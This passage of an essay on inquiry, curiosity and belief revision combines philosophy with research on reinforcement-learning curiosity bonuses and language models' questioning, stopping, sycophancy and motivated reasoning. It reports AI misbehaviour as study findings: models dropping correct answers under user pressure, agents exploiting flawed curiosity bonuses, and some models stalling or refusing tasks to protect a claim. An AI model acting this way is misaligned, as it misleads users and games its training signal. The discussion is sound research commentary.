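The American philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce thought that inquiry begins with discomfort. *The Fixation of Belief* (1877) describes doubt as "an uneasy and dissatisfied state" that we struggle to escape, and calls this struggle inquiry. It describes belief as a calm state that we don't wish to leave. On this account, the woman climbs the ladder because her doubt bothers her, and she goes back to bed once she is convinced that the noise comes from a squirrel.

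Peirce calls this irritation the "only immediate motive" for inquiry, which leaves room for less immediate ones. In *Of Inquiry*, a draft from 1872, he grants that we want beliefs that guide our actions well. But he thinks this desire can restart an inquiry only by making us doubt something we believed. The woman may be sure about the squirrel until she realizes she assumed it because her neighbour had squirrels. Then she doubts again and goes back up.

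Peirce's account is better at explaining why inquiry starts than at explaining what would satisfy it. A woman who hears a squirrel in her attic may wonder what the noise is. If her husband persuades her that it is only the wind, her doubt disappears as completely as if she had found the squirrel, but she hasn't found out what is in the attic. People also seek out doubts they could easily avoid, for example by buying detective novels. So they seem to want answers as well as relief from uncertainty.

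### Curiosity without thoughts about one's own mind

Curiosity is traditionally understood as a desire to know. Philosophers call this account metacognitive because the desire is partly about the person's own mind. Peter Carruthers objects that such a desire is too sophisticated for many animals that seem curious. Young rats in a new maze run along the corridors and sniff the corners. Monkeys and pigeons will give up some of a reward to learn whether food is coming, even when they cannot affect whether it comes. Yet it is controversial whether even monkeys can represent their own knowledge.

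Carruthers proposed that curiosity is a desire-like attitude directed at a question, such as "what is that?" It moves an animal to do things that tend to produce an answer, without the animal needing to think about its own mind. Carruthers and Williams (2019) use this account to explain animals' searches for information in *Comparative Metacognition*.

Something must trigger curiosity, and the obvious candidate is noticing one's own ignorance, which would again require self-knowledge. Carruthers replied that ignorance can cause curiosity without the animal representing that ignorance. Suppose a chimpanzee hears the second-ranking male threaten the leader. Her brain builds up support for each possible winner, but neither gets far enough ahead to settle the matter, so she looks up to watch. Carruthers later suggested that the brain has a separate signal of ignorance, because curiosity often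 starts at once. Proust (2019) takes a middle position, arguing that animals monitor their progress towards information without representing their mental states as mental states. She and Goupil have since suggested that signals of a need for information produce a distinctive feeling, which drives the search. This feeling resembles Peirce's irritation.

A later paper, *The Motoric Theory of Curiosity*, drops the question from its account of curiosity as well. A simple question has either been answered or not, but a rat's curiosity about a maze fades gradually as it explores. A more complicated question, about which landmarks the rat needs to find its way, could fit this gradual change but seems too sophisticated for a rat. On the motoric theory, a signal of ignorance directly makes sniffing, approaching or watching attractive, and learning is then rewarding. Similarly, a hungry animal wants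 to eat the thing in front of it without having nutrition as a goal. Children learn to ask questions because asking has led to rewarding discoveries.

### Open questions

Jane Friedman (2017), in *Why Suspend Judging?*, groups curiosity with wondering and deliberating as "interrogative attitudes", which are directed at questions. A person can be curious *whether* there is a squirrel in the attic, but not curious *that* there is one. Anyone with such an attitude has the question on their "research agenda", Friedman's term for the set of questions a person aims to answer. A detective and a rubbish collector may pick up the same items at a crime scene, but only the detective is inquiring into the crime, because only she aims to answer questions about it.

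Friedman argues that people inquire into a question if and only if they suspend judgement about it. She takes suspending judgement to be an attitude that keeps the question open. It must involve more than having no belief about the answer, since a rock has none either. The attitude doesn't require constant activity, but it makes someone at least a little sensitive to information that bears on the answer.

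One of Friedman's arguments is that it sounds odd to say "I know who won the election, but I'm curious about who won." People can be in this state, and she describes spending twenty minutes wondering where her keys are when she knows that she put them in her tennis bag. But she thinks something has gone wrong in such cases, and proposes an Ignorance Norm: someone who knows the answer to a question ought not to be inquiring into it. The norm makes sense if inquiring into a question involves suspending judgement about it, because suspending judgement conflicts with believing the answer. Double-checking seems to be an exception, but Friedman replies that it is inappropriate in one respect, though it may still be the right thing to do overall.

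The other half of her claim, that everyone who suspends judgement is inquiring, is more doubtful. Someone may suspend judgement about whether the Milky Way has an even number of stars and have no wish to look into it. Friedman could say that such a person would still pay attention if the answer turned up, but that is a very weak kind of inquiry.

Her account explains why a credence of 0.5 differs from an open question. A system can output 0.5 without aiming to improve on it. If it does have that aim, it should look for information that bears on the question and stop once it knows the answer.

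### Bonuses for surprise and for learning

Engineers have been trying to build curiosity into learning agents since 1991. An agent that learns from rewards may wander through a maze for a long time before it finds the prize, so developers add a bonus for exploring. Bhaskara and Wang (2026), in *Curiosity-Critic*, trace the idea to Jürgen Schmidhuber. His agent has a world model, a network that predicts what will follow each action, and the bonus is the size of its mistake:

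r = ‖θ(s, a) − s′‖

Here r is the bonus, s is the agent's current situation, a is its action, s′ is the next situation, and θ(s, a) is the world model's prediction of s′. The double bars stand for the distance between the prediction and s′.

Another kind of bonus rewards information gain, which is how far an observation changes the agent's credences:

D = Σ Cr′(x) ln(Cr′(x) / Cr(x))

Here D is the KL divergence between the new and old credences, measured in nats, x stands for each possibility in turn, Cr(x) is the agent's credence in x before the observation, Cr′(x) is its credence in x afterwards, and ln is the natural logarithm. An agent can't know D before it looks, but it can average D over the results it thinks possible, which gives the expected information gain.

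In the earlier example of two coins, one has landed heads once in two tosses and the other twenty times in forty. An observer who began with a uniform prior predicts 0.5 for both. If heads count as 1 and tails as 0, her prediction will be off by 0.5 however the coin lands, so the first kind of bonus is the same for both coins. The second kind differs between them. After another head, her credence in each possible bias b is multiplied by b / 0.5, so D is the average of ln(b / 0.5) under her new credences. D is the same after a tail, because she had seen equal numbers of heads and tails.

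| Tosses so far | Prediction error on the next toss | Information gained about the coin's bias |
|---|---|---|
| 1 head in 2 | 0.5 | 0.110 nats |
| 20 heads in 40 | 0.5 | 0.012 nats |
| 2,000 heads in 4,000 | 0.5 | 0.0001 nats |

Another toss of the first coin is worth about nine times as much as another toss of the second. After 4,000 tosses, almost nothing is left to learn, but the bonus for prediction error has not fallen.

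### The noisy television

An agent rewarded for prediction error would keep tossing a fair coin forever, because it could never learn to predict the result. Researchers call this the noisy television problem, because a screen full of random images has the same effect. In *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning* (2018), Burda and others trained agents on a curiosity bonus alone. Some learned to play Atari games, and one got through more than 11 levels of a Mario game. The researchers then put a television in a maze and let the agent change the channel at random. *How to Stay Curious while Avoiding Noisy TVs using Aleatoric Uncertainty Estimation* (2021) reports that this "remote control" defeated an earlier fix, which had counted only errors about things the agent could affect.

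Schmidhuber had already proposed another repair in 1991, which was to reward the fall in prediction error after each step of learning. The world model learns nothing from random images, so on average they bring very little reward. But the fall after a single observation is an erratic measure. Later researchers trained several world models and rewarded disagreement between them, which is more reliable but takes a lot of computation. Others rewarded the agent's error in predicting the output of a fixed, randomly built network for each observation. That error falls as an observation becomes familiar, and the agent doesn't have to predict what will come next.

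Most of this work is now old, but *Beyond Noisy-TVs* (2025) still calls reliable exploration near a noisy television an open problem. Bhaskara and Wang train a second network to estimate how much error will remain once the world model has learned all it can, and subtract that estimate from the current error to get the bonus. For a coin that lands heads 90% of the time, a prediction of 0.5 is off by 0.5. A fully trained model would predict 0.9 and be off by 0.9 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.18 on average, so the bonus starts at 0.32 and shrinks as the model learns. For a fair coin, the same prediction of 0.5 gives a bonus of zero. Their method beat several older ones, though they tested it only in a small grid world.

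### Whether language models ask when they are unsure

Pre-training on existing text includes no bonus of this kind, but language models can still ask questions, search for documents and, as in ProteinWorld, choose experiments. *Shoot First, Ask Questions Later?* (Grand, Pepe and colleagues, 2025) compared models with 42 people at a version of the game Battleship. A player called the Captain tries to sink ships hidden on a board and may ask up to 15 yes-or-no questions of a partner who can see them. If the partner is reliable, a question gives the most information when the Captain thinks "yes" and "no" are equally likely, and none when the answer follows from what the Captain has already been told.

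People and OpenAI's GPT-5 rarely asked worthless questions, but 14.6% of the questions from GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, and 18.5% of those from Meta's Llama-4-Scout were worthless. GPT-4o and Llama-4-Scout seem to violate Friedman's norm, although they may have failed to work out that they already had the answer. They also asked 14 or 15 questions in a typical game, while people and GPT-5 asked about 8. Using the whole allowance was not a mistake in itself, because asking questions carried no penalty.

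Each model suggested several questions, and a program picked the most informative one. This almost eliminated worthless questions, but the two weaker models aimed only slightly better, apparently because they used the answers poorly.

Jiahao You, Ziye Jia and colleagues (2026), in *Language models seek help despite guaranteed score losses in question answering*, gave seven open-weight models 2,291 multiple-choice questions. The models could either answer or consult an expert whose accuracy was given in the prompt, and they lost points for waiting for the expert. They consulted more often when they were less confident, which is how doubt should work on Peirce's account. But they also consulted when doing so could only lower their score. A correct answer earned 1 point and a wrong one earned 0, so at the highest penalty, 1.5 points, consulting left a model with −0.5 points at best. At that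 penalty, the seven models still consulted the expert between 20.8% and 94.1% of the time.

The models' requests for help depended on their doubts, but hardly at all on whether the expert could resolve them. When help was free, replacing an expert who was right 60% of the time with one who was right 95% of the time should have raised the rate of consulting by 42 to 72 percentage points in models that were maximizing their expected score. The actual changes ranged from a fall of 4.3 points to a rise of 5.6. In five models, adding that the expert would reply after 0 seconds raised the rate, in one case by 23 points. Curious people may give up rewards to learn something useless, as monkeys and pigeons do, but even models that wanted the answer more than a high score should have preferred the more accurate expert.

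The seven models were fairly small, and You and colleagues had switched off their written reasoning. In a wider test of 46 models, however, at least 16 consulted the expert more than half the time at the highest charge. Poor calculation may partly explain this. The seven models almost always identified the larger of two numbers, but when they had to use accuracies and costs to work out which action would score more, they were right only 58.5% to 69.0% of the time.

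### Whether they stop

Kappel and Moeller held that judging someone to know the answer moves us to end an inquiry. People also give up when a search is getting nowhere. Zhang, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Judged Useless, Queried Anyway*, gave agents eight actions to answer a question that required two facts, using a search tool that sometimes returned only irrelevant paragraphs. When asked, the models called a broken tool's results useless 97% to 100% of the time. But after five such results in a row, five of the seven agents stopped searching and answered on at most 7% of questions. Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 stopped on one of 284 questions, though it got 114 of them right when the researchers forced it to answer at that point.

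The agents may have kept searching because they had not been told that their searches were limited. Once told, the smaller models did answer, but mostly with their last allowed action. When the researchers doubled the limit, the answers moved from the eighth action to the sixteenth. Llama-3.1-8B's own estimates favoured answering immediately at 595 points, but it answered at only 32 of them. Claude Sonnet 5 was the only agent whose stopping depended partly on the evidence without prompting. The other agents' stopping reliably followed the evidence only when an outside program forced them to answer after five useless results.

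In a more extreme example from *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026), a model given a garbled string wrote that it should ask the user for clarification. It then kept analysing the string for another 19,498 tokens, until it reached its length limit.

Other agents stop searching too soon. *HALT* (2026) reports that a 7-billion-parameter search agent stopped before it had the evidence it needed on 51% to 79% of questions, depending on the question set. *DoGBench* (2026) cites one finding that search agents trained by reinforcement learning answered too early in 76.5% of runs, and another that models may stop after a certain number of turns instead of checking for a decisive fact. The research agents in *Search Discipline for Long-Horizon Research Agents* (2026) tended to write their reports after one shallow pass, and an outside program had to make them continue.

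The right number of searches depends on the task. *Over-Searching in Search-Augmented Large Language Models* (2026) points out that a medical diagnosis justifies more searching than a casual chat. But stopping at a deadline and stopping after a fixed number of turns are both flawed, because neither depends on how far the agent has resolved the question.

Stopping when the model seems sure isn't a complete solution either. *InfoGatherer* (2026) criticizes MediQ, a question-asking system that stops when the model's repeated answers agree. The answers may come to agree because the model has rationalized its first guess, without learning anything new. The woman's doubt about the attic ended similarly, when her husband persuaded her that it was the wind.

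### What a curiosity bonus amounts to

A desire to know something ends when one finds it out. The agent in front of the television keeps watching even though it isn't finding anything out. A bonus for prediction error is therefore, if it is a desire at all, a desire for surprise rather than a desire to know.

A bonus for information gain comes closer, since an agent that seeks information will leave the television once it has learned that the images are random. But D compares the agent's credences only with each other, not with the truth. Suppose a false rumour takes an agent from 0.5 to 0.95, which earns it 0.49 nats, and a correction then brings it back to 0.5, which earns 0.83. The agent has collected about 1.3 nats and is no better informed about the rumour's subject than when it started. A sensible agent would soon stop trusting the source, but the bonus rewards changes of mind whether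 or not they are improvements. It also does not depend on the subject matter, so learning the results of two coin tosses can earn more than learning the answer to an important question.

*BAMDP Shaping* (2024) treats a curiosity bonus as a stand-in for the value of information, meaning how much the information will help the agent earn other rewards later. Watching television has no such value, so an agent that watches it is exploiting a flaw in the bonus. On this reading, the bonus is just a schedule for exploration, which an agent can follow without any interest in what it finds. When developers use the bonus only in training, the schedule explains everything the agent does. The bonus doesn't give the agent a desire for information, for the same reason that a score for accuracy doesn't give the ferry model a desire to be accurate.

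An agent that itself estimates how much it would learn, and weighs this against other rewards before acting, is a better candidate for having a desire. On the metacognitive account, it would be curious only if it represented knowing as a goal, and on Carruthers's earlier account, only if it represented a question. On the motoric theory, it would have most of what makes a rat curious: a signal of ignorance, an attraction to investigating and a reward for learning. Anyone who thinks the rat is curious but the agent is not has to say what else the rat has. One answer is that the rat needs to know its surroundings to stay alive, but this again raises the question of whether wanting the truth has to depend on simpler desires.

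### Seeking evidence and absorbing it

The ferry model only takes in the evidence it is given, while the woman with the torch looks for evidence. This difference can have a large effect even between two ideal Bayesians. Suppose a fugitive is hiding in a block of sixteen flats, four to a floor. A detective who chooses her own yes-or-no questions can start by asking whether he is on the first two floors, keep halving the remaining flats, and find him with four questions. A detective who receives a report on one flat at a time, in random order, needs more than eight reports on average.

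A system that seeks information can also correct a biased sample, for example by talking to the tenants when all the reports have come from the landlord. But seeking can introduce bias too. *DoGBench* cites evidence that language models tend to look for examples that confirm their first hypothesis, so a system that receives a fair sample may form more accurate beliefs than one that searches for its own evidence.

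Seeking information is better evidence of a desire to know than absorbing it, because seeking is something the system does, often giving up something else to do so. Seeking is not enough by itself, since the agents that kept using a broken search tool were seeking too. We would expect a system that wants an answer to prefer sources that can provide it, but the models studied by You and colleagues barely showed this preference. GPT-5's questions in Battleship came closer to what we would expect, but the game had assigned it the task of finding the ships.

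A more telling experiment would let a model toss either of the two coins, even though this would set back its assigned task. Researchers would check whether it chose the coin that had been tossed twice and stopped when further tosses would teach it little. An agent built to maximize information gain might pass this test, so the researchers should add an informant whose reports are dramatic and often false. A system that wanted to know about the coins would have no reason to keep consulting him, unlike one that just wanted to change its mind.

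## Revision driven by something other than evidence

Two exam papers contain the same four odd mistakes, and the headteacher concludes that a boy called Tom copied from his neighbour. Tom's mother sees the same papers and decides that both boys must have learned the mistakes from the same tutor. Desires other than the desire for truth can affect what someone believes, and her wish for an honest son seems to have influenced her conclusion. Such motives are easiest to detect when a belief departs from the evidence, because a belief that fits the evidence needs no further explanation.

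### Motivated reasoning and dissonance

In a 1990 review, the psychologist Ziva Kunda argued that people tend to reach the conclusions they want to reach, but only if they can find reasons that look respectable. Psychologists call this motivated reasoning. Eric Mandelbaum has proposed that people have a "psychological immune system" that protects the beliefs they identify with. Evidence against such a belief feels like an attack, and people may respond by holding the belief more firmly.

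According to Leon Festinger's theory of cognitive dissonance, people feel uncomfortable when their beliefs clash with their actions, and they reduce the discomfort by changing one or the other. In Harvard's *Can AI be as irrational as we are or even more so* (2025), the psychologist Mahzarin Banaji gives the example of a smoker who learns how dangerous smoking is. A rational agent would stop, but the smoker is more likely to find fault with the evidence, or to think of a grandmother who smokes heavily at ninety.

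Tom's mother may have no such motive, though. She has known him for fifteen years, which gives her evidence that the headteacher lacks. Or she may defend him out of habit, because people have always praised her for standing by her children. The same explanations could apply when a language model changes its answer under pressure. The pressure may have been reasonable evidence, training may have left the model with a habit of giving in, or a desire-like state may have caused the change.

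### Disagreement as testimony

Researchers call a model's tendency to go along with its users sycophancy. *Are You Sure You're Sure?* (2026) cites an earlier finding that asking "are you sure?" made models change their answers on 46% of classifications, averaged over ten models and seven tasks. *FIGS* (2026) reports that eight newer models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, were still often sycophantic in longer conversations.

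Giving up a correct answer is not always a mistake, because a user's disagreement is testimony. Suppose a model has a credence of 0.8 in its answer to a question with two options, and a user who is right about such questions 70% of the time prefers the other option. The model's credence should become:

(0.8 × 0.3) / (0.8 × 0.3 + 0.2 × 0.7) = 0.63

It should keep its answer. But if it had started at 0.6, the same calculation would give 0.39, and it should switch, even if its first answer was right.

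A model can also revise a belief in the right direction for the wrong reason. *BASIL* (2025) compares models' probabilities with the Bayesian answer, and reports that sycophancy worsened the probabilities of models that had already moved too far on the evidence, but usually improved those of models that had moved too little. For example, if the evidence supports 0.8 and a model has reached only 0.6, a user's enthusiasm may push it to 0.75, which is more accurate even though the enthusiasm isn't evidence.

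Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026), in *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, tested how far testimony explains the behaviour of four recent models, two from OpenAI and two from Anthropic. They took multiple-choice questions that a model had answered correctly, added a claim in favour of a plausible wrong option, and varied the claim's source. The models followed experts and reference works far more often than they followed users. They also followed a source more often when the prompt gave it a better record of accuracy. When the user and a more trustworthy source backed different wrong answers, models that changed their answer mostly chose the source's.

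This looks like weighing evidence, though perhaps with too much weight on weak evidence. But models followed an unsupported claim more often when it came from the user than when it came from a neutral third party. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) also reports that models agreed more when users challenged them more aggressively. Apart from what the speaker's confidence conveys, a demand that the model correct itself immediately contains little more information about the answer than a polite objection does.

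### Whether models want approval

If a model accepts a user's false claim to please the user, it should do so less when the user can't see the answer. Shapira and colleagues told models either that the user would see their answer and might respond, or that only an independent grader would see it. In both cases, they also told the models that the score depended only on factual correctness. The user's false claim had about the same effect in both cases.

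This is good evidence against a desire for this user's approval, but weaker evidence against a habit. Someone who grew up saying "please" may say it to a ticket machine out of habit, without wanting the machine's approval.

*Are You Sure You're Sure?*, however, cites a study that traced sycophancy to the late layers of a model, where something overrode an internal representation that was already correct. If the model still represents the right answer while giving the user's, it may not have revised its belief at all. But a model might handle any new information this way, including a correction from a reliable reference book. To find out, researchers would have to check whether a well-supported correction also leaves the old representation in place.

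Shapira and colleagues found a very small set of weights that supported sycophancy in open-weight models. When they set those weights to zero, sycophancy fell considerably and other abilities stayed largely intact, but the models also became less responsive to corrections from reliable sources. Sycophantic updating and updating on reliable corrections therefore seem to rely on some of the same weights.

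Deference to users and deference to more credible sources also vary together between models. In a test where the suggested answer was right half the time, Claude Opus 5 adopted the user's suggestion in 21% of cases and Claude Sonnet 5 in 78%. When the suggestion came from a more credible source, the rates were 27% for Opus 5 and 98% for Sonnet 5. Opus 5 was harder to persuade in general, including by many sources it should have listened to, so its lower rate with users is not good evidence of independent thinking.

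*FIGS* reports that a prompt to put accuracy first reduced sycophancy in all eight models tested, which suggests that some of their yielding had not reflected their best estimate of the truth. But the same prompt made most of the models colder towards users. Shapira and colleagues found that prompts against sycophancy also made models less willing to accept reliable corrections, so such prompts may work partly by making models stubborn.

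*Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating* (2026) describes a comparison that would separate stubbornness from good judgement. In one condition, the user merely prefers a wrong answer and asks whether the model is sure. In another, the model receives a reference note containing real evidence. In a third, the user presents the content of that note as a personal opinion. A model that weighs evidence should resist the unsupported preference and respond to the note's content in both forms, though perhaps slightly less when it comes from the user. A model that aims to please should give way whenever the claim comes from the user.

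### What training contributes

The usual explanation of sycophancy is that people give higher ratings to answers that agree with them, so training on ratings teaches models to agree. To check this, Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Blame The Preferences*, tested three small open models at each stage of their training. After pre-training, developers usually fine-tune a model to imitate example replies (instruction tuning), and then train it on people's preferences between replies. The table shows how often each model abandoned a correct answer when a user argued against it.

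| Model | After pre-training | After instruction tuning | After preference training | Final version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmolLM3 3B | 65.9% | 53.4% | 48.0% | 42.6% |
| OLMo 3 7B | 78.4% | 60.5% | 63.8% | 67.9% |
| Tülu 3 8B | 59.0% | 50.9% | 45.1% | 45.7% |

The models gave way most often before preference training, which rewards them for pleasing people. This training reduced the rate in two of the three models. Yang and colleagues also measured agreement with users' opinions and flattery of users' self-image. Across the three measures and three models, preference training increased sycophancy in four of nine comparisons, by an average of 4.2 percentage points.

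The largest later increase was in OLMo 3, whose rate of agreement with users' opinions rose from 81.8% to 93.5%. This increase is hard to attribute to a reward for approval because it came after preference training, during a stage that rewards answers a program can verify.

So the simple explanation based on ratings is probably wrong for these models, but other parts of training may still be responsible. In ordinary text, people often concede when they meet an objection, and a model trained to predict that text will learn to do the same. Instruction tuning then adds many examples of obliging replies. When Yang and colleagues looked for training data that activated a model's internal direction for sycophancy, the four highest-scoring datasets for every model came from instruction tuning. They point out that this association doesn't prove causation, and large commercial models may have had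 much more preference training.

### Holding to a first answer and overreacting to criticism

What a model has already written also affects whether it revises its beliefs. In *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change*, Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025) asked Google's Gemma 3 12B which of two latitudes belonged to a given city. They then gave it advice from an imaginary second language model, stated how accurate that model was, and let Gemma answer again. Unlike a person, who would remember her first answer, a language model has only its input, so the researchers could hide Gemma's answer by replacing it with "xx".

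Gemma changed its answer 32.5% of the time when it couldn't see its first answer and 13.1% when it could. Seeing the answer also raised Gemma's confidence in it by about 0.21, although it gave the model no new information about the city. Gemma wasn't just copying the displayed answer. In an easier task, picking the even number out of two, the researchers sometimes replaced its correct answer with the wrong one, and Gemma changed the wrong answer 74.5% of the time. The bias toward the displayed answer disappeared when the researchers attributed that answer to another model.

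Gemma also reacted too strongly to disagreement. When its own answer was hidden, contrary advice lowered its confidence 2.58 times as much, on average, as it should have under Bayes' rule, while supportive advice had almost exactly the right effect. If an adviser who is right 60% of the time disagreed, an ideal observer would switch answers only if its own confidence was below 0.6, but Gemma switched more often than not until its confidence reached 0.92. Even when the adviser was right 50% of the time, no better than chance, Gemma tended to switch if its confidence was below 0.77.

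Neither bias is a reasonable response to evidence, and the overreaction to criticism isn't an attempt to please a user, since the adviser was another model. Two learned habits fit better than the drive for consistency that Kumaran and colleagues see in the attachment to a first answer. Someone who wanted to have been right would discount criticism and welcome support, but Gemma gave more weight to criticism. Both habits are common in ordinary text, where speakers usually stick to what they have said but often back down when someone contradicts them.

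The researchers found similar biases in GPT-4o, which is also old now. Shapira and colleagues' newer experiments included conversations in which a model had already committed itself to the correct answer, and credible sources still swayed it. Because these experiments did not hide the models' own answers, they don't show how much attachment to a first answer remains.

### The Putin essays

Psychologists study dissonance by persuading people to argue for something they don't believe. Someone who opposes a health policy but agrees to write an essay in its favour often likes the policy better afterwards. The change is larger if she thinks she chose to write the essay, and it may not happen if her employer ordered her to.

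In *Kernels of Selfhood*, Lehr, Saichandran and colleagues (2025) repeated this procedure with GPT-4o. The model wrote an essay for Vladimir Putin, against him, or on a neutral topic, and then rated him on four scales. The researchers told it to ignore the essay and rely on its broad knowledge. In one version they told the model which essay to write. In the other they said it could choose freely, but that one kind of essay would be more useful to them.

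The essays affected the ratings in both versions. Ratings after favourable and hostile essays differed by 3.2 standard deviations when the model had followed an order and by 4.2 when it had apparently chosen. Differences in essay quality, as rated by another language model, didn't account for the effect of choice. Lehr and colleagues conclude that GPT-4o has something that functions like a human sense of self, but they leave open how closely its behaviour resembles the way people change their attitudes.

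About three-quarters of that difference appeared even when the model was given no choice, whereas people ordered to write an essay usually change their attitudes little. Most of the effect therefore doesn't resemble human dissonance. Cummins, Elson and Hussey (2025), in *Cognitive dissonance in large language models is neither cognitive nor dissonant*, found that GPT-4o's ratings also shifted when the user supplied the essay. They argue that the model responds to whatever text is in its input, whoever wrote it. However, they repeated only Lehr and colleagues' first study, which did not compare choosing with obeying, so the extra effect of choice still needs an explanation. In *Reply to Cummins et al* (2025), Lehr and colleagues answer that they had claimed only that the model mimics dissonance, and present new data against the criticism.

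Self-perception theory could explain the choice effect without any appeal to discomfort. If a stranger freely chooses to write in praise of a politician, we infer that she likes him, and we infer less if her boss told her to. The theory holds that people draw such inferences about themselves. GPT-4o may have done the same from the text of its conversation. Researchers could test this by showing a second model the transcript and asking it to predict how the writer would rate Putin. If choice affects its predictions in the same way, the original effect probably comes from an inference about the writer.

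The model may also have recognized the experiment. Lehr and colleagues used a standard instruction from dissonance research, which was probably in GPT-4o's training data. *Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal* (2026) shows that recognition can have a large effect in a different classic experiment, in which a unanimous group gives an obviously wrong answer. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B never followed the group until the researchers named the experiment. It then conformed in 83.3% of trials, and in 39.2% when the task was a counterfactual version. Two Llama models hardly conformed in either case. A convincing test of dissonance would need a procedure that isn't described in textbooks.

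### Partisan characters and long conversations

Developers and researchers can also give a model a political identity. *Political Persuasion and Endorsement in Large Language Models* (2026) describes an experiment in which models judged social media messages as either a neutral user or one with left- or right-wing views. The neutral versions generally didn't endorse messages that used persuasion techniques. The partisan versions were more polarized, especially about those messages. This resembles motivated reasoning, but the researchers had told the models to act as partisans, so any motive may belong only to the character the model was playing.

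A model's views can shift without such a request. *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models* (2025) reports that GPT-5's stated beliefs shifted by 54.7% after ten rounds of discussion about moral dilemmas and safety, and that Grok 4's shifted by 27.2% on political issues after it read texts from the opposing side. The models' choices of tools changed in the same direction, so the shifts affected their behavior as well as their stated views.

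It is hard to tell how much of this movement was a mistake, because reading the other side's arguments should sometimes change a reader's mind. *BeliefShift* (Myakala, Agrawal and Manche, 2026) distinguishes revision, which new evidence causes, from drift, which repeated nudging causes. The paper applies this distinction to users, but it works for models as well. Researchers could separate the two by giving a model equally good arguments from both sides in different orders. If the model always ends up agreeing with the side it read last, its view depends on something other than the quality of the arguments. This result would not show that the model has a motive, since a bias toward recent text would have the same effect.

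### Beliefs that ought to resist

An immune system for beliefs would protect some beliefs more than others. Sokol, Ganapini and Chawla (2026), in *Do LLMs have core beliefs?*, call a belief "core" if so much else depends on it that giving it up would force changes everywhere. They tested five claims, including that the Earth is round, that 2 + 2 = 4 and that Madrid is the capital of Spain. Each model first rejected the corresponding falsehood. The researchers then applied twenty kinds of pressure in conversation, such as appeals to friendship and arguments that a language model can't really know anything, but offered no evidence about the claims themselves.

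All eight models from October 2025 eventually gave in on the tested claims, typically after three to eight turns. Eight successors from February 2026 resisted longer, and appeals to friendship had less effect on them. But they too gave in when the researchers led them from "I cannot verify my own knowledge" to doubt about a particular fact. This is poor reasoning, because a general worry about one's reliability gives no special reason to doubt that Madrid is the capital of Spain.

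The test is severe, because Sokol and colleagues counted a model as giving in if it endorsed the falsehood or suspended judgement in at least one of five runs. They also did not put any people through the same conversation. Some of the models may have been playing along with the user, although the researchers excluded openly hypothetical answers. Still, the models tended to hold out until they ran out of replies and then give in, whereas a person who can't answer a clever sceptic usually goes on believing that the Earth is round.

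Motivated reasoning in people often appears as too much resistance to changing a belief, but these models gave in too easily. Some newer models came closest to showing a protective motive when they stalled, refused or failed at a task rather than give up a claim. But Sokol and colleagues note that OpenAI and Anthropic have described working to reduce sycophancy in their models, so the resistance may be another trained habit. They suggest checking whether it extends to claims and forms of pressure that the training didn't cover.

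### Motivated updating without a motive

Cheng, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Using Cognitive Models to Improve Language Model Simulation of Human Persuasion Games*, produced the pattern of motivated reasoning on request. They gave language models the role of a court in real trials from London's Old Bailey and revealed the evidence in three stages. In one condition, the prompt instructed the model to follow Bayes' rule. In another, it contained an equation for motivated updating:

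new credence = χ × old credence + (1 − χ) × Bayesian credence

Here χ is a number from 0 to 1 that measures how strongly the court clings to its starting point. These are the conviction rates after the first stage, when the court had seen either the evidence most favourable to the defence or the evidence most favourable to the prosecution:

| Model | Bayes' rule, defence evidence | Bayes' rule, prosecution evidence | Motivated updating, defence evidence | Motivated updating, prosecution evidence |
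|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 21.9% | 87.0% | 15.4% | 77.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 44.7% | 87.0% | 17.1% | 52.8% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 11.6% | 55.5% | 6.6% | 21.8% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 24.2% | 84.9% | 50.6% | 96.4% |

The first three models convicted less readily under the motivated rule, while Llama-3.3-70B convicted more readily. Cheng and colleagues conclude that large models can follow such rules from a prompt but small ones can't do so reliably. They then trained small models with a reward for matching the equations, which reduced the average error of Llama-3.1-8B from 0.237 to 0.175 in settings that were not in its training. The reward depended only on how far a model's answer was from the equation's, so neither verdict was rewarded for its own sake.

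Even without an equation, the models convicted more often when the strongest evidence for the prosecution came first. Cheng and colleagues compare this with motivated updating in people, but the court in the game had no reason to prefer a conviction. They also report that convictions fell sharply when weak evidence followed strong evidence, which is hard to explain if the models were sticking to a first impression.

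The pattern can't reveal a motive, because the equation gives the same result with or without one. Suppose Tom's mother starts with a credence of 0.1 that he copied, and the papers ought to raise it to 0.6. If χ is 0.6, she ends up at 0.6 × 0.1 + 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.30. A stranger with the same starting point and the same χ, who is merely slow to change his mind about anything, also ends up at 0.30.

What makes the mother's updating motivated is the reason χ has the value it does. In the theory behind the equation, she trades the cost of departing from the evidence against the benefit of staying near a belief she likes. In a simple version, the cost of departing from the Bayesian credence is the square of the distance from it, and the cost of leaving the favoured belief is k times the square of the distance from that. Her total cost is then proportional to:

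χ² + k(1 − χ)²

This is lowest when χ = k / (1 + k). If she doesn't care about the belief, k is 0 and she follows Bayes' rule. If k is 1.5, χ is 0.6. Unlike the slow stranger's, her χ therefore changes with what she cares about.

### Changing what the model stands to gain

A test for a motive should keep the evidence fixed and vary what the model would gain if a claim were true. Suppose three copies of a model read the same laboratory reports on a batch of paint. One copy has a task it can finish only if the paint is safe, another has a task it can finish only if the paint is unsafe, and the third has no task. Each copy then privately gives a probability that the paint is safe, which the researchers score for accuracy. If only the reports influenced the copies, the three probabilities should agree.

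Even if the copies with tasks each lean towards the convenient answer, the text describing the task may have caused the difference, just as the essays affected GPT-4o's ratings. A fourth copy should read about a different agent that needs the paint to be safe. If that copy leans just as far, the bias doesn't depend on the model's own goals. The researchers could also let the copies order more tests. A copy that orders a second test only after bad news, and leaves an unwelcome report unread when it can, would be protecting the convenient belief in several ways.

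This behaviour could be imitation of stories in the training text, as could a request to inspect the wind gauge. Imitation would be a less likely explanation if the bias grew with how much the model would sacrifice to finish its task. None of the experiments on sycophancy, first answers or essays comes close to meeting this standard. Learned habits and too much trust in weak testimony explain most of their results.

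### Whether this deflates the human case

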